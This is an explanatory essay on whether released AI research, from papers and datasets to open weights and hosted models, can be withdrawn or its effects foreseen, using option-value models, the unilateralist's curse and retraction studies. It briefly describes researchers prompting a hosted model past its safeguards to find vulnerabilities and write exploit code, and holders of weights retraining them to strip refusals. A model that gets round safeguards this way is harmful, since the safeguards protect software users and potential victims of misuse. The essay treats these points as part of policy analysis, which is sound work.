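# Whether published AI research can be withdrawn and its effects foreseen

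## What is released, and what it means to undo or foresee it

Releasing AI research means making it available outside the group that produced it, as a paper, a dataset, a program or a working model. Anyone deciding on a release has to consider whether they could take it back if it went badly, and whether they can tell beforehand that it will. Whether they could take it back depends mostly on what other people receive.

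Anthropic, an American AI company, released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as hosted access, meaning that customers sent requests to a model that stayed on computers the provider controlled. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to a company statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everybody. On 1 July it switched the model back on with an extra filter (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

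Mistral AI, a French company, could not have done the same with its model Mixtral 8x7B, because it had published the model's weights over BitTorrent. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run it and to train it further. BitTorrent is a file-sharing protocol in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another, with no central server to shut down. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, used Mixtral in a 2024 report to illustrate that developers who publish weights cannot revoke access to them.

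### Forms of release

Weights and hosted access are two of the things a group can release, and the group keeps a different amount of control over each.

| What goes out | What the recipient then has | What the publisher still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Knowledge of a method, or just the news that it works | Nothing, once someone has understood it |
| Paper | A text, perhaps detailed enough to repeat the work | Its own copy and any notice attached to it |
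| Code | A program to run and change | Its own repository, later versions, licence terms |
| Dataset | Files to copy and train on | Its own download page, licence terms |
| Weights | A model to run, alter and pass on | Its own download page, later versions, licence terms |
| Hosted access | Answers from a model that stays elsewhere | The model itself, its filters and who may use it |
| Outputs | Text, code, images or sound | Terms of use |

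A dataset continues to affect the models trained on it after its download page is gone. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that the Pile, a 1,346-gigabyte text collection, was used in many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA. Code may be of little use by itself, since outsiders mostly cannot run it if it depends on libraries that only its developers have. Outputs can give other people some of a hosted model's ability even if its weights are never released, because developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a technique called distillation.

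Licence terms are a weak form of control. Many companies that publish weights withhold the training code and data and set conditions on use, which is why the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "open-weight" rather than "open source". But these conditions bind only people the publisher can find and sue, and NTIA observes that the licences can be hard to enforce.

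The host of a model can monitor how people use it, limit their request rate, cut off a customer, change the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and adds that a developer loses all of them over any copy of the weights that someone has downloaded. The new holder can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms and pass on the result, and the developer may never find out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point when it calls open-weight releases irreversible.

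### Four ways to undo a release

But "irreversible" is too coarse, because undoing a release can mean at least four things. Someone might want to end supply, which is what withdrawal means here; recall the copies that others hold, by retrieving or disabling them; only repair a flaw in copies already in use; or reverse what the work has done in the world. Success at one of these is little indication of success at the others.

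Microsoft released its speech synthesiser VibeVoice-TTS to the public on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it removed the code from its repository, after finding that people were using the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. By then users had posted a public backup, and copies kept circulating. The withdrawal was also partial, because the project page of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) still links to a version of the speech model's weights.

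Bengio and colleagues say that published weights cannot be recalled wholesale. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user can find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks in the weights and methods for inferring which original model a variant descends from, but these only identify a copy and do not disable it. NTIA points out that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. In principle, then, a legal order could achieve a limited recall where withdrawal had failed, by having a copy of a large model in a rented data centre disabled while the download links still worked.

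Hosted access has its clearest advantage when a model needs repair. The trouble with Fable 5 began when researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it past its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Every user got the repair at once, but also more false alarms on harmless coding work. People kept any answers they had obtained before the shutdown. A developer of open weights can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it, and products built on the old version inherit its flaws.

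Effects in the world are the hardest to take back, even for a company that hosts the model. Closing a web page does not retract what the model has already told people. In late 2025 Google's model Gemma produced a false claim about Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, who accused the company of defamation. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its public web tool, but left it available to developers through a programming interface. Weeks later, on 21 November, the senator was still writing to Google's chief executive to complain that he had not dealt with the matter, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), which gives only her side of the dispute.

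### From released work to effect

Foreseeing the effects of a release also takes several judgements, any of which can be wrong. A released work has an effect only if it gives somebody a capability, somebody uses that capability, and the use changes something.

To predict what published work will enable people to do, a forecaster has to estimate what outsiders will manage with the equipment they have. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised graphics processors even in compressed form, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, not counting servers. They put the hardware for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, at about $256,000. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which is built on v3, has distilled versions small enough to run on a personal computer, and a forecast based on the price of running the full-size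 model would have missed them. The forecast would also have to account for how others might retrain the model to remove its refusals.

The next thing to foresee is who will use the capability, how many of them there will be, and what they will use it for. Possible misuses are easy to list, and Microsoft's documentation for VibeVoice names impersonation, fraud and disinformation. It is much harder to predict how many people will try them, or how soon. That depends as much on convenience as on ability. Solaiman and colleagues argue that a well-designed interface brings in experts from other fields who could never have run a model from the command line, but also malicious people with no technical skill.

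The effect depends on how other people respond. A false allegation does damage if people believe it, and a method of attacking a program does little if its makers have already fixed the vulnerability. Bengio and colleagues call such estimates complex and dependent on context, partly because the features that help in medicine or research can also help someone who means harm. Errors in one step of a forecast also affect the later steps. If harm grows roughly in proportion to use, a forecaster who judges a model's abilities perfectly but is wrong by a factor of ten about how many people will misuse it will be wrong about the harm by about the same factor.

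### Marginal effect, substitutes and complements

Even a correct forecast of what happens after a release does not tell us what the release caused. For that one needs the marginal effect, the difference between what happens with the release and what would have happened without it:

marginal effect = outcome with the release − outcome without it

The second term is a counterfactual, so nobody observes it directly. It depends on substitutes, meaning other routes to an equivalent capability.

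Fable 5 is an example of this. The Amazon researchers had prompted it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from rival developers, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, these models were substitutes for Fable 5 on these tasks, and its release had almost no marginal effect on them. Anthropic had a commercial reason to reach that conclusion. It reports that government researchers agreed its safeguards were strong, but that doesn't confirm the claim about substitutes.

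The comparison also covers only what the bypass exposed. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, so by its account that ability had no substitute. Safeguards kept ordinary users from using it. A prompting technique that defeated all of them would be a complement, meaning a separate tool, technique or skill that makes a released work more useful or more harmful. The Amazon technique was a weak complement, but a stronger one could have made the marginal effect large without any change to the model. A provider that hosts a model can block a new complement, whereas someone who holds the weights can add any complement they like, including the graphics processors that others lack and would need to run Llama 3.1.

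NTIA based its analysis of open weights on marginal effects. It counts a risk only if the risk is greater with published weights than without them, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA included the last condition because restrictions work best on models that nobody has yet released. But the condition also makes each irreversible release part of the baseline for judging the next. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on knowledge relevant to biological risk, leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. Under NTIA's test, releasing another such model would therefore add little to that risk.

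Releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. Suppose that each of ten successive releases raises the number of people able to do some harmful thing by 5%. No single step would cause much concern, but the total rise is 63%. Bengio and colleagues warn of this compounding, and NTIA itself says that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Marginal effect is therefore the right measure of what one release contributes, but a poor guide to whether the combined effect of all releases is acceptable.

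### The Collingridge dilemma

Foreseeing a release's effects and being able to undo it are in tension, a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must both know about them and be able to change the technology, which is seldom possible at the same time. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

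His example was the motor car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not foresee smog or leaded petrol. Later generations could see the problems, but by then so much else had been built around the car that it was hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes this difficulty to growing interdependence, because changing one developed technology means changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, adds that a technology also acquires supporters with an interest in its survival, who obstruct control.

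Releasing a model's weights leads quickly to the second half of the dilemma, the loss of control. The car took decades to become hard to change, and the obstacle was cost. A publisher of weights loses control at the first download, before anyone depends on the model. A hosted model can become entrenched as customers build on it, as the car did, but its owner can still turn it off. Whether a model is hosted or its weights are released, its effects are hard to know early. NTIA concedes that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after their release. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed.

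Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless in a technology's early years, so he relied on corrigibility, which means choosing the option whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and corrected cheaply. He also held that one can judge corrigibility from the system itself, without knowing how the world will treat it. This seems right for AI releases, since one can know without forecasting harm that hosted access is easier to correct than open weights. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much of it is worth paying for without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. This also seems right, and much of the disagreement over open weights is about this tradeoff, because keeping a model hosted means giving up private use on one's own machines, independent study and cheap adaptation to neglected languages. Staged release, which OpenAI tried with its language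 model GPT-2 in 2019, provides some information before the last step, and economists use models of waiting to try to estimate what that information is worth.

Croy responds to the dilemma by arguing that prediction is a matter of degree. He points out that people in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling find that authors cite Collingridge more often than they engage with his work. They also draw a related possibility from that work, that knowledge of a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes when knowledge of a new technology is missing.

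Evidence on whether anyone can undo a release of AI research comes from records of attempted withdrawals, experiments on released weights, and measurements of how long others take to catch up. Evidence on whether anyone could have foreseen its effects comes from old forecasts checked against what happened, trials of how people use a system, and pre-release tests scored afterwards. Formal models of how much foresight an irreversible step requires connect the two questions.

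## Formal models of an irreversible release

The usual argument for caution over a release that nobody can undo has four steps:

1. Once the work is out, its publisher cannot get it back.
2. Nobody yet knows whether it will do serious harm.
3. Waiting would bring information about that.
4. So waiting has some value, even if releasing now looks good on average.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the size of the benefit and the harm, how likely the harm is, and how good the information will be. Economists studying wilderness worked out how to combine these quantities in the 1970s.

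*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) study decisions such as whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. The obvious method, comparing the average payoff from developing with the average payoff from preserving, undervalues preservation because it ignores that people who preserve the area today can still develop it later, once they know more.

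The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that a government could turn into farmland. The government knows what the farmland would yield, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting and then converting it is worth 140 in either case. If the government waits to find out, it gets 320 or 140, rather than the 320 or 60 it would get by committing now to keeping the forest forever.

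As a general rule, people who ignore the chance to learn will underrate waiting, though waiting is not always best. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise the 1974 result as a stronger claim, that a decision-maker will delay, even at some loss, when the choice is all-or-nothing and irreversible, future benefits are uncertain, and there is a chance to learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, work through a case where all these conditions hold but immediate development is still best, because its early profits are large enough.

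### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. In this invented example, there is a 95% chance that the model is harmless and publishing it is worth 10, and a 5% chance that it is harmful and publishing it is worth −100. The laboratory could instead wait for a safety test, which would reduce the value of publishing a harmless model to 9. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, the laboratory withholds the weights and gets 0.

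releasing now = (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5

waiting for a perfect test = 0.95 × 9 = 8.55

waiting for a useless test = (0.95 × 9) − (0.05 × 100) = 3.55

Releasing the model now has positive expected value, but waiting for a perfect test nearly doubles that value. Waiting for a useless test only reduces it, because the laboratory publishes the same model later.

Real tests are somewhere in between. If a test raises no false alarms and catches a share *s* of harmful models, waiting is worth 3.55 + 5*s*. This exceeds 4.5 once *s* is above 19%, so a test that missed four in five harmful models would still be worth waiting for, though only just. The threshold is this low because the harm is ten times the size of the benefit. If the test also wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and the laboratory never releases them, the threshold rises to 36%.

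Economists use the term quasi-option value for the amount that the chance to learn adds to the value of waiting. With a perfect test, that is 8.55 − 3.55 = 5. Fisher and Hanemann stress that this figure is never negative, whereas the net advantage of waiting over acting now can be. In the example, the net advantage is 8.55 − 4.5 = 4.05. If delay reduced the benefit by 6 instead of 1, waiting would be worth only 3.8 even with a perfect test, less than the 4.5 from acting now, and the laboratory should publish at once. The two figures are easy to confuse, partly because the OECD calls the net figure quasi-option value. Traeger (2014) distinguishes them as the value of learning if one waits and the net value of waiting.

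The other inputs may matter more than either figure. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that quasi-option value affected the decision much less than ordinary valuation questions did, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. The same could easily be true of AI. If the harm in the example is −200 rather than −100, the value of releasing now falls from 4.5 to −0.5, and nobody can estimate the harm from a new model to within a factor of two.

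The argument also assumes that waiting brings information, which is not always true. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Fisher and Hanemann discuss another case, where only acting brings the information. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, so the prospect of learning is a reason to drill the first well. By contrast, a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone clearing it. Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions are like the biologist's.

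AI releases seem to combine learning before release with learning from use. A laboratory can measure whether its model writes working malware without publishing anything, but it will struggle to find out how many people would use the model for that until they have it. Even then, as Fisher and Hanemann point out, a lot depends on how much one has to do in order to learn. If a hosted service with a few thousand customers would reveal most of what the laboratory wants to know, the need to learn from use is no reason to publish the weights, which is the idea behind staged release.

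A release can also be partial, as when a laboratory publishes the paper without the code, or a small model without the large one. *Information and the concept of option value* reports that some of the conclusions need modifying when the choice is how much to do, rather than whether to act. The chance to learn can even favour a bigger first step. For example, a firm that has to buy machinery before it knows the price of its product may, under some assumptions about production, buy more machinery if it expects to learn the price before hiring workers. Narain and colleagues argue that such cases mostly fit the original result once one defines flexibility properly, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. If they are right, the case for caution also applies to partial releases, though anyone relying on it should check whether the first step would make later choices more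 valuable.

### Rivals and the unilateralist's curse

So far only one laboratory could release the model. Suppose now that a rival may publish the same thing during the wait. If the model is harmless, little changes, because the public gets the delayed benefit of 9 from somebody. If it is harmful, the damage happens whatever the test finds. Let *r* be the chance that a rival publishes a harmful model. Then:

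waiting for a perfect test = 8.55 − 5*r*

This drops below 4.5 once *r* passes 81%. With an imperfect test that raises no false alarms, waiting is worthwhile only if *s* × (1 − *r*) is more than 0.19. A 50% chance of a rival release, for instance, raises the share of harmful models that the test has to catch from 19% to 38%.

This chance can be high even if every group means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several groups, any of which can take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value to everyone, makes a random error, and acts if its estimate is positive. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the probability that at least one of *N* groups takes it is:

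1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of ten groups independently has a 10% chance of releasing the work by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. This holds even if no group is biased or selfish, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overrates an object tends to win an auction.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real example. In the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy kept the public out of policy. The curse also applies to reversible steps, but more mildly, because the optimists then mostly waste everyone's effort.

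When the worked example includes the curse, a laboratory with nine such rivals faces a 61% chance that at least one of them will publish a harmful model, so its test has to catch at least 49% of harmful models to be worth waiting for. With sixteen rivals, even a perfect test isn't worth waiting for. These figures assume that the groups err independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, the chance that at least one of ten groups makes the mistake falls from 65% to 10%, the same as for a single group. Real laboratories read one another's papers and use similar tests, so the true chance is probably between those two figures.

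Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each group becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Groups could share their data and reasoning, though with dangerous research, sharing these may itself amount to release. They could also set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, a group that would act on any positive estimate if it were the only one should require an estimate of 0.54 if there are two groups and 1 if there are four, where 1 is the typical size of an error. Groups could also vote. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of error and need a majority to go ahead, the chance of a wrong release falls from 65% to about 1 in 7,000, again assuming independent errors. But a vote among those able to act may favour action, because groups that thought the technology was a bad idea never learned to build it.

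An obvious objection is that many mavericks in history were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless America's position in Vietnam was, and most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. They also suggest that past scholars were so deferential that the curse pushed them towards the right amount of boldness. That last answer is a large concession, because it makes the value of conformity depend on whether researchers today are too timid or too bold, which can't be determined from the model. But the objection has less force for published weights than for whistleblowing, because a group that wrongly holds back a model can usually publish it the next year but can't take back one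 it wrongly published.

By this arithmetic about rivals, seventeen laboratories could each conclude that the other sixteen make testing pointless. They would all publish untested models, for an expected value of 4.5, when they could have had 8.55 by all waiting for a perfect test. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore think that researchers should leave "someone else will publish it" out of their decisions and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right where researchers can influence one another's norms. It is less convincing where a rival will plainly ignore them, because researchers then lose something by holding back without changing the outcome.

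### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The worked example also treats harm as a single number, but the same publication may help both people who want to misuse it and people trying to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe list factors for judging which effect is larger.

How much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another. Publication also does little for attackers who don't read research, can't apply it, or lack something else they need for an attack. Attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge for attacks, for example by studying a detector to evade it.

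Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders. They also ask how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and, if it does, how hard it will be to get everyone to adopt it. Their comparison between reporting a software flaw and publishing AI research that people could misuse depends mostly on the last two questions.

| | Flaw in software | Misuse of AI |
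|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some states might, but few people outside AI research could have had the original idea |
| Does a good fix exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks, which removes the flaw completely | Sometimes, but the weakness may be a useful habit, such as knowing people by their voice |
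| Can the fix spread? | Yes, by automatic update or a single change to a website | Slowly, if many people have to change how they behave |

In one of their cases, criminals committed fraud by using synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. No patch will stop people trusting a familiar voice. Software might detect the fake, but someone would have to monitor ordinary calls and put up with false alarms. Detection can also make attackers' output harder to catch. When the makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, removed every article their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Other fields face similar problems. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and admitted that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys.

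The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use it but not to have discovered it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this range depends on what is released. A new idea mainly helps skilled researchers who hadn't thought of it, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and weights are most useful to people who couldn't afford to train the model.

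They tentatively conclude that publication will damage security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They consider only security, so this doesn't settle whether to publish. AI has also moved partly into the area where they thought disclosure worked best, because models such as Fable 5 now find flaws in software, which programmers can patch. But releasing such a model differs greatly from reporting one flaw, because it gives everybody a way to find many flaws at once, and a patch protects only those who install it. So it matters a great deal who gets the ability first.

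### Who a delay affects

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models what happens when a laboratory keeps its weights private. Outsiders must then develop their own model, steal one or wait for a rival's. Skilled adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, may get a substitute sooner than defenders, who include hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. If so, withholding the weights delays the defenders more.

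In the model, each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If a group's rate is λ, its average wait is 1/λ. Commey uses rates of 0.95 a year for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years.

The first result concerns how long each group has the capability while the laboratory withholds the model. Commey gives less weight to later years, at a discount rate ρ. A group that finds a substitute at time *T* then has discounted access worth e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ. Since the average of e^(−ρ*T*) over all possible waits is λ/(λ + ρ), we get:

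expected discounted access = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Discounted access rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so the faster group gets more access. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and the defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. Withholding gives the adversaries an advantage here, but only of about 0.18 discounted years.

The second result is about what immediate release adds. At time *t*, the probability that a group would still have no substitute is e^(−λ*t*). A release gives the capability to everyone at once, so it makes a difference exactly where a group would otherwise have gone without:

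capability added at time *t* = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to each group. If *q* is 1 for every group, then at one year, release adds 0.39 units for skilled adversaries, 0.50 for defenders, and nearly 1 for opportunists, the low-skilled attackers who Commey assumes have almost no chance of finding a substitute.

This result measures who gains capability, not whether release is a good idea. If we weigh the three groups equally, release adds 0.50 to defenders and 1.39 to people who may do harm, so for release to break even, a unit of capability would have to do about 2.8 times as much good in a defender's hands as it does harm in an attacker's. The comparison between defenders and skilled adversaries is also fragile. With these rates, it reverses at one year if the model is more than 28% more useful for attack than for defence. It also reverses if defenders find substitutes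 faster than adversaries do. Commey gives an example with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, in which release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders.

The rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are assumptions, and Commey lists both among quantities that nobody has measured. Researchers have measured how far open models trail closed ones, but a particular hospital or criminal group may not be able to use a model as soon as it appears. Another assumption is that groups find substitutes independently, but a release such as DeepSeek's R1 gives everyone who can run it a substitute on the same day.

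Commey then compares four policies, adding estimates of misuse, defence, other benefits and irreversible losses. The policies are controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions. Controlled access is best where misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes, and open weights with few restrictions are best where misuse is very low. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% and controlled access in 18.3%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they change with the ranges of the assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. The model is useful for finding out which facts a release decision depends on, but it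 doesn't support a general preference for open or closed models.

### Objections to the argument from irreversibility

Supporters of open weights mostly accept that nobody can undo a release, but they object to what people infer from that. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay on his site dri.es, Dries Buytaert, who founded the Drupal web-publishing project, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restriction. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes much the same concession.

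Irreversibility alone can't justify withholding a paper, because readers can't unlearn any paper and nothing could then be published. In a 1974 passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher write that irreversibility does not rule an action out, and that its effect is "to reduce the benefits," which one then weighs against the costs as usual. The reduction can be zero. Waiting has no option value if no result that a laboratory could plausibly get would change its mind about publishing, which is the case for most research. In the worked example, waiting even for a perfect test is no longer worthwhile once the chance of harm falls below about 1%.

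A harder objection is that substitutes exist. Buytaert would have governments ask whether a release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and whether blocking it would reduce the danger or just move the release to another country. Commey considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding another one deprives defenders of it without weakening that state, so the only remaining reasons to withhold it are to prevent misuse by others and avoid lasting losses.

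But a substitute for one group may not be a substitute for another. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against reasoning only from the most capable attackers, since many others have less talent and computing power. In Commey's model, these are the people to whom release adds nearly a full unit. The objection is therefore strong against withholding a model to hold back a rival state, but much weaker against withholding it to hinder thousands of amateur fraudsters. The objection is also weaker if the substitute does not exist yet. Withholding a model is nearly pointless when anyone can already download an equivalent, but if a rival might publish one next year, withholding leaves a year to prepare, and the rival's publication may itself depend on what other laboratories do.

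Waiting can also be irreversible, because some of the benefits it gives up may never come back. The AI Frontiers commentary warns that if open models always trail the best closed ones, businesses and public bodies could come to depend on a few companies for technology they can't inspect or adapt. Such dependence could be very hard to reverse. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where spending on emissions cuts and the warming that follows from not spending may both be irreversible.

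This increases the loss from waiting but doesn't defeat the argument for it. In the worked example, a perfect test stops being worth the wait once the delay removes more than about 5.3 of the original benefit of 10. A few weeks' delay is unlikely to remove that much, though a delay of years might. Commey's results also suggest that lost benefits deserve more attention than they get in arguments about security. As he increased the benefits of openness from the bottom to the top of their range, the share of cases in which controlled access was best fell from 31.5% to 6.5%. When he sped up adversaries' access to substitutes, the share fell only from 25.3% to 12.9%.

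The loss of benefits is a stronger objection to withholding a model permanently than to delaying its release. In the worked example, never publishing the model is worth 0, while publishing it untested is worth 4.5. Option value gives a laboratory a reason to wait only while it is still learning something.

That distinction also helps with a dispute about evidence. Buytaert would block a release only on clear evidence of catastrophic danger, and AI Frontiers' commentator opposes restrictions that rest on speculative projections. These standards are defensible for permanent bans but too strict for a short delay, which is meant to produce the evidence. In the worked example, a 5% chance of harm is ample reason to wait for a decent test. The commentator would accept mandatory outside evaluations before a release, if necessary, followed by a documented decision. The remaining disagreement is therefore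 about what to do if the evaluation is inconclusive. Someone who thinks further testing would settle the matter should wait again. Otherwise, they have to decide based on the expected outcomes.

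## What happened when papers, datasets, code and models were withdrawn

The argument for waiting assumes that a publisher can't take a release back. People have tried to take back every form of AI research, and how far they succeeded depends on what they had released and on whether taking it back means no longer distributing it, recalling copies, repairing them or reversing their effects.

### Papers

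When a paper turns out to be wrong, journals generally retract it rather than try to remove it. Retraction usually means leaving the paper online with a notice that readers should no longer rely on it. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) counts 46,087 retractions by ten publishers since 1997. It distinguishes retraction from removal, in which the publisher takes the text off its site and may keep a private copy. Because a retracted paper usually stays available, retraction works only if people who have the paper see the notice.

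Retracted papers often remain in the data used to train language models, with no sign that they were retracted. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers that developers use to train language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. He estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them, roughly a third. For health and biology, the share was nearly half. He then checked a sample of 145 and found that for 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

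Gracia also drew a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 listed in a citation database, 212 (53%) were cited in work published a year or more after the retraction. The 397 papers received 2,210 of these late citations, an average of 5.6 each, but the median was 1 and a single paper received 637. So a typical retracted paper gets one late citation or none, while a few are still cited often. The same database marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so authors who cited them could have found out.

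Gracia registered the methods and predictions behind these figures in advance, but he worked alone, co-founded a company that develops related tools, and had one AI model do almost all the reading and judging. No person checked the retraction results. His first test of the title matching failed, with 25 correct matches out of 30. He kept the method and tested it on 150 new cases, of which 145 were correct, so the count of papers in the collection is probably about right. His attempt to find out how later authors had used the retracted papers also failed its check, mainly because publishers' websites blocked the AI reader. Of the 24 citations it could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the paper's results. Gracia reports these as individual cases, not as a measurement.

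An earlier and larger study, Hsiao and Schneider's *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (2021), found much the same. Of 13,252 passages that cited a biomedical paper after its retraction, only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. However, retraction does lead to fewer citations. In *Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community*, Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012) compared retracted biomedical articles with similar articles that stayed in good standing, and found that retraction caused a steep and lasting fall in citations. Retraction puts many authors off a paper, but most of those who still cite it seem not to know it was retracted.

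Another of Gracia's experiments suggests that the problem is that notices get separated from their texts. He showed five language models pairs of passages from European Union law, one as first published and one as later corrected, and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, little better than chance. When both passages were dated and the corrected one was labelled as a correction, the four larger models chose it 99–100% of the time. The test was easy, since the label nearly revealed the answer. Still, a label attached to the text seems to work much better than a notice on the publisher's site.

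Retraction suits only some problems. Journals mostly retract papers for errors, invented data, plagiarism and rigged peer review, and readers who learn that a result is unreliable have a reason not to use it. If a paper is dangerous because its method works, a retraction gives nobody a reason to stop using the method, and it may draw attention to the paper. Some publishers also rarely retract anything. Oppenlaender finds that 98.3% of the 354 retractions by ACM, a large computing society, relate to a single incident, and ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high."

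### Datasets

Dataset creators more often try to end supply altogether. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied what happened after two such withdrawals. DukeMTMC was footage from eight surveillance cameras that had filmed people on Duke University's campus without their consent. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of face images. Their creators took both down in 2019, after an investigation by two researchers and reporting by the *Financial Times*. Peng and colleagues date both withdrawals to April, but *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) says DukeMTMC was removed on 2 June.

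Peng and colleagues first listed each dataset's derivatives, meaning datasets that reused its images or added labels to them, and models that other people had trained on them. For each dataset, they then collected about 1,400 papers that cited it or one of its derivatives. One of them read each paper in a 20% sample to record what its authors had actually used. The table shows the uses they found in papers published in 2020.

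| Dataset | Original dataset | Derived datasets | Models trained on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | 1 | 72 | 0 | 73 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 11 | 17 | 26 | 54 |

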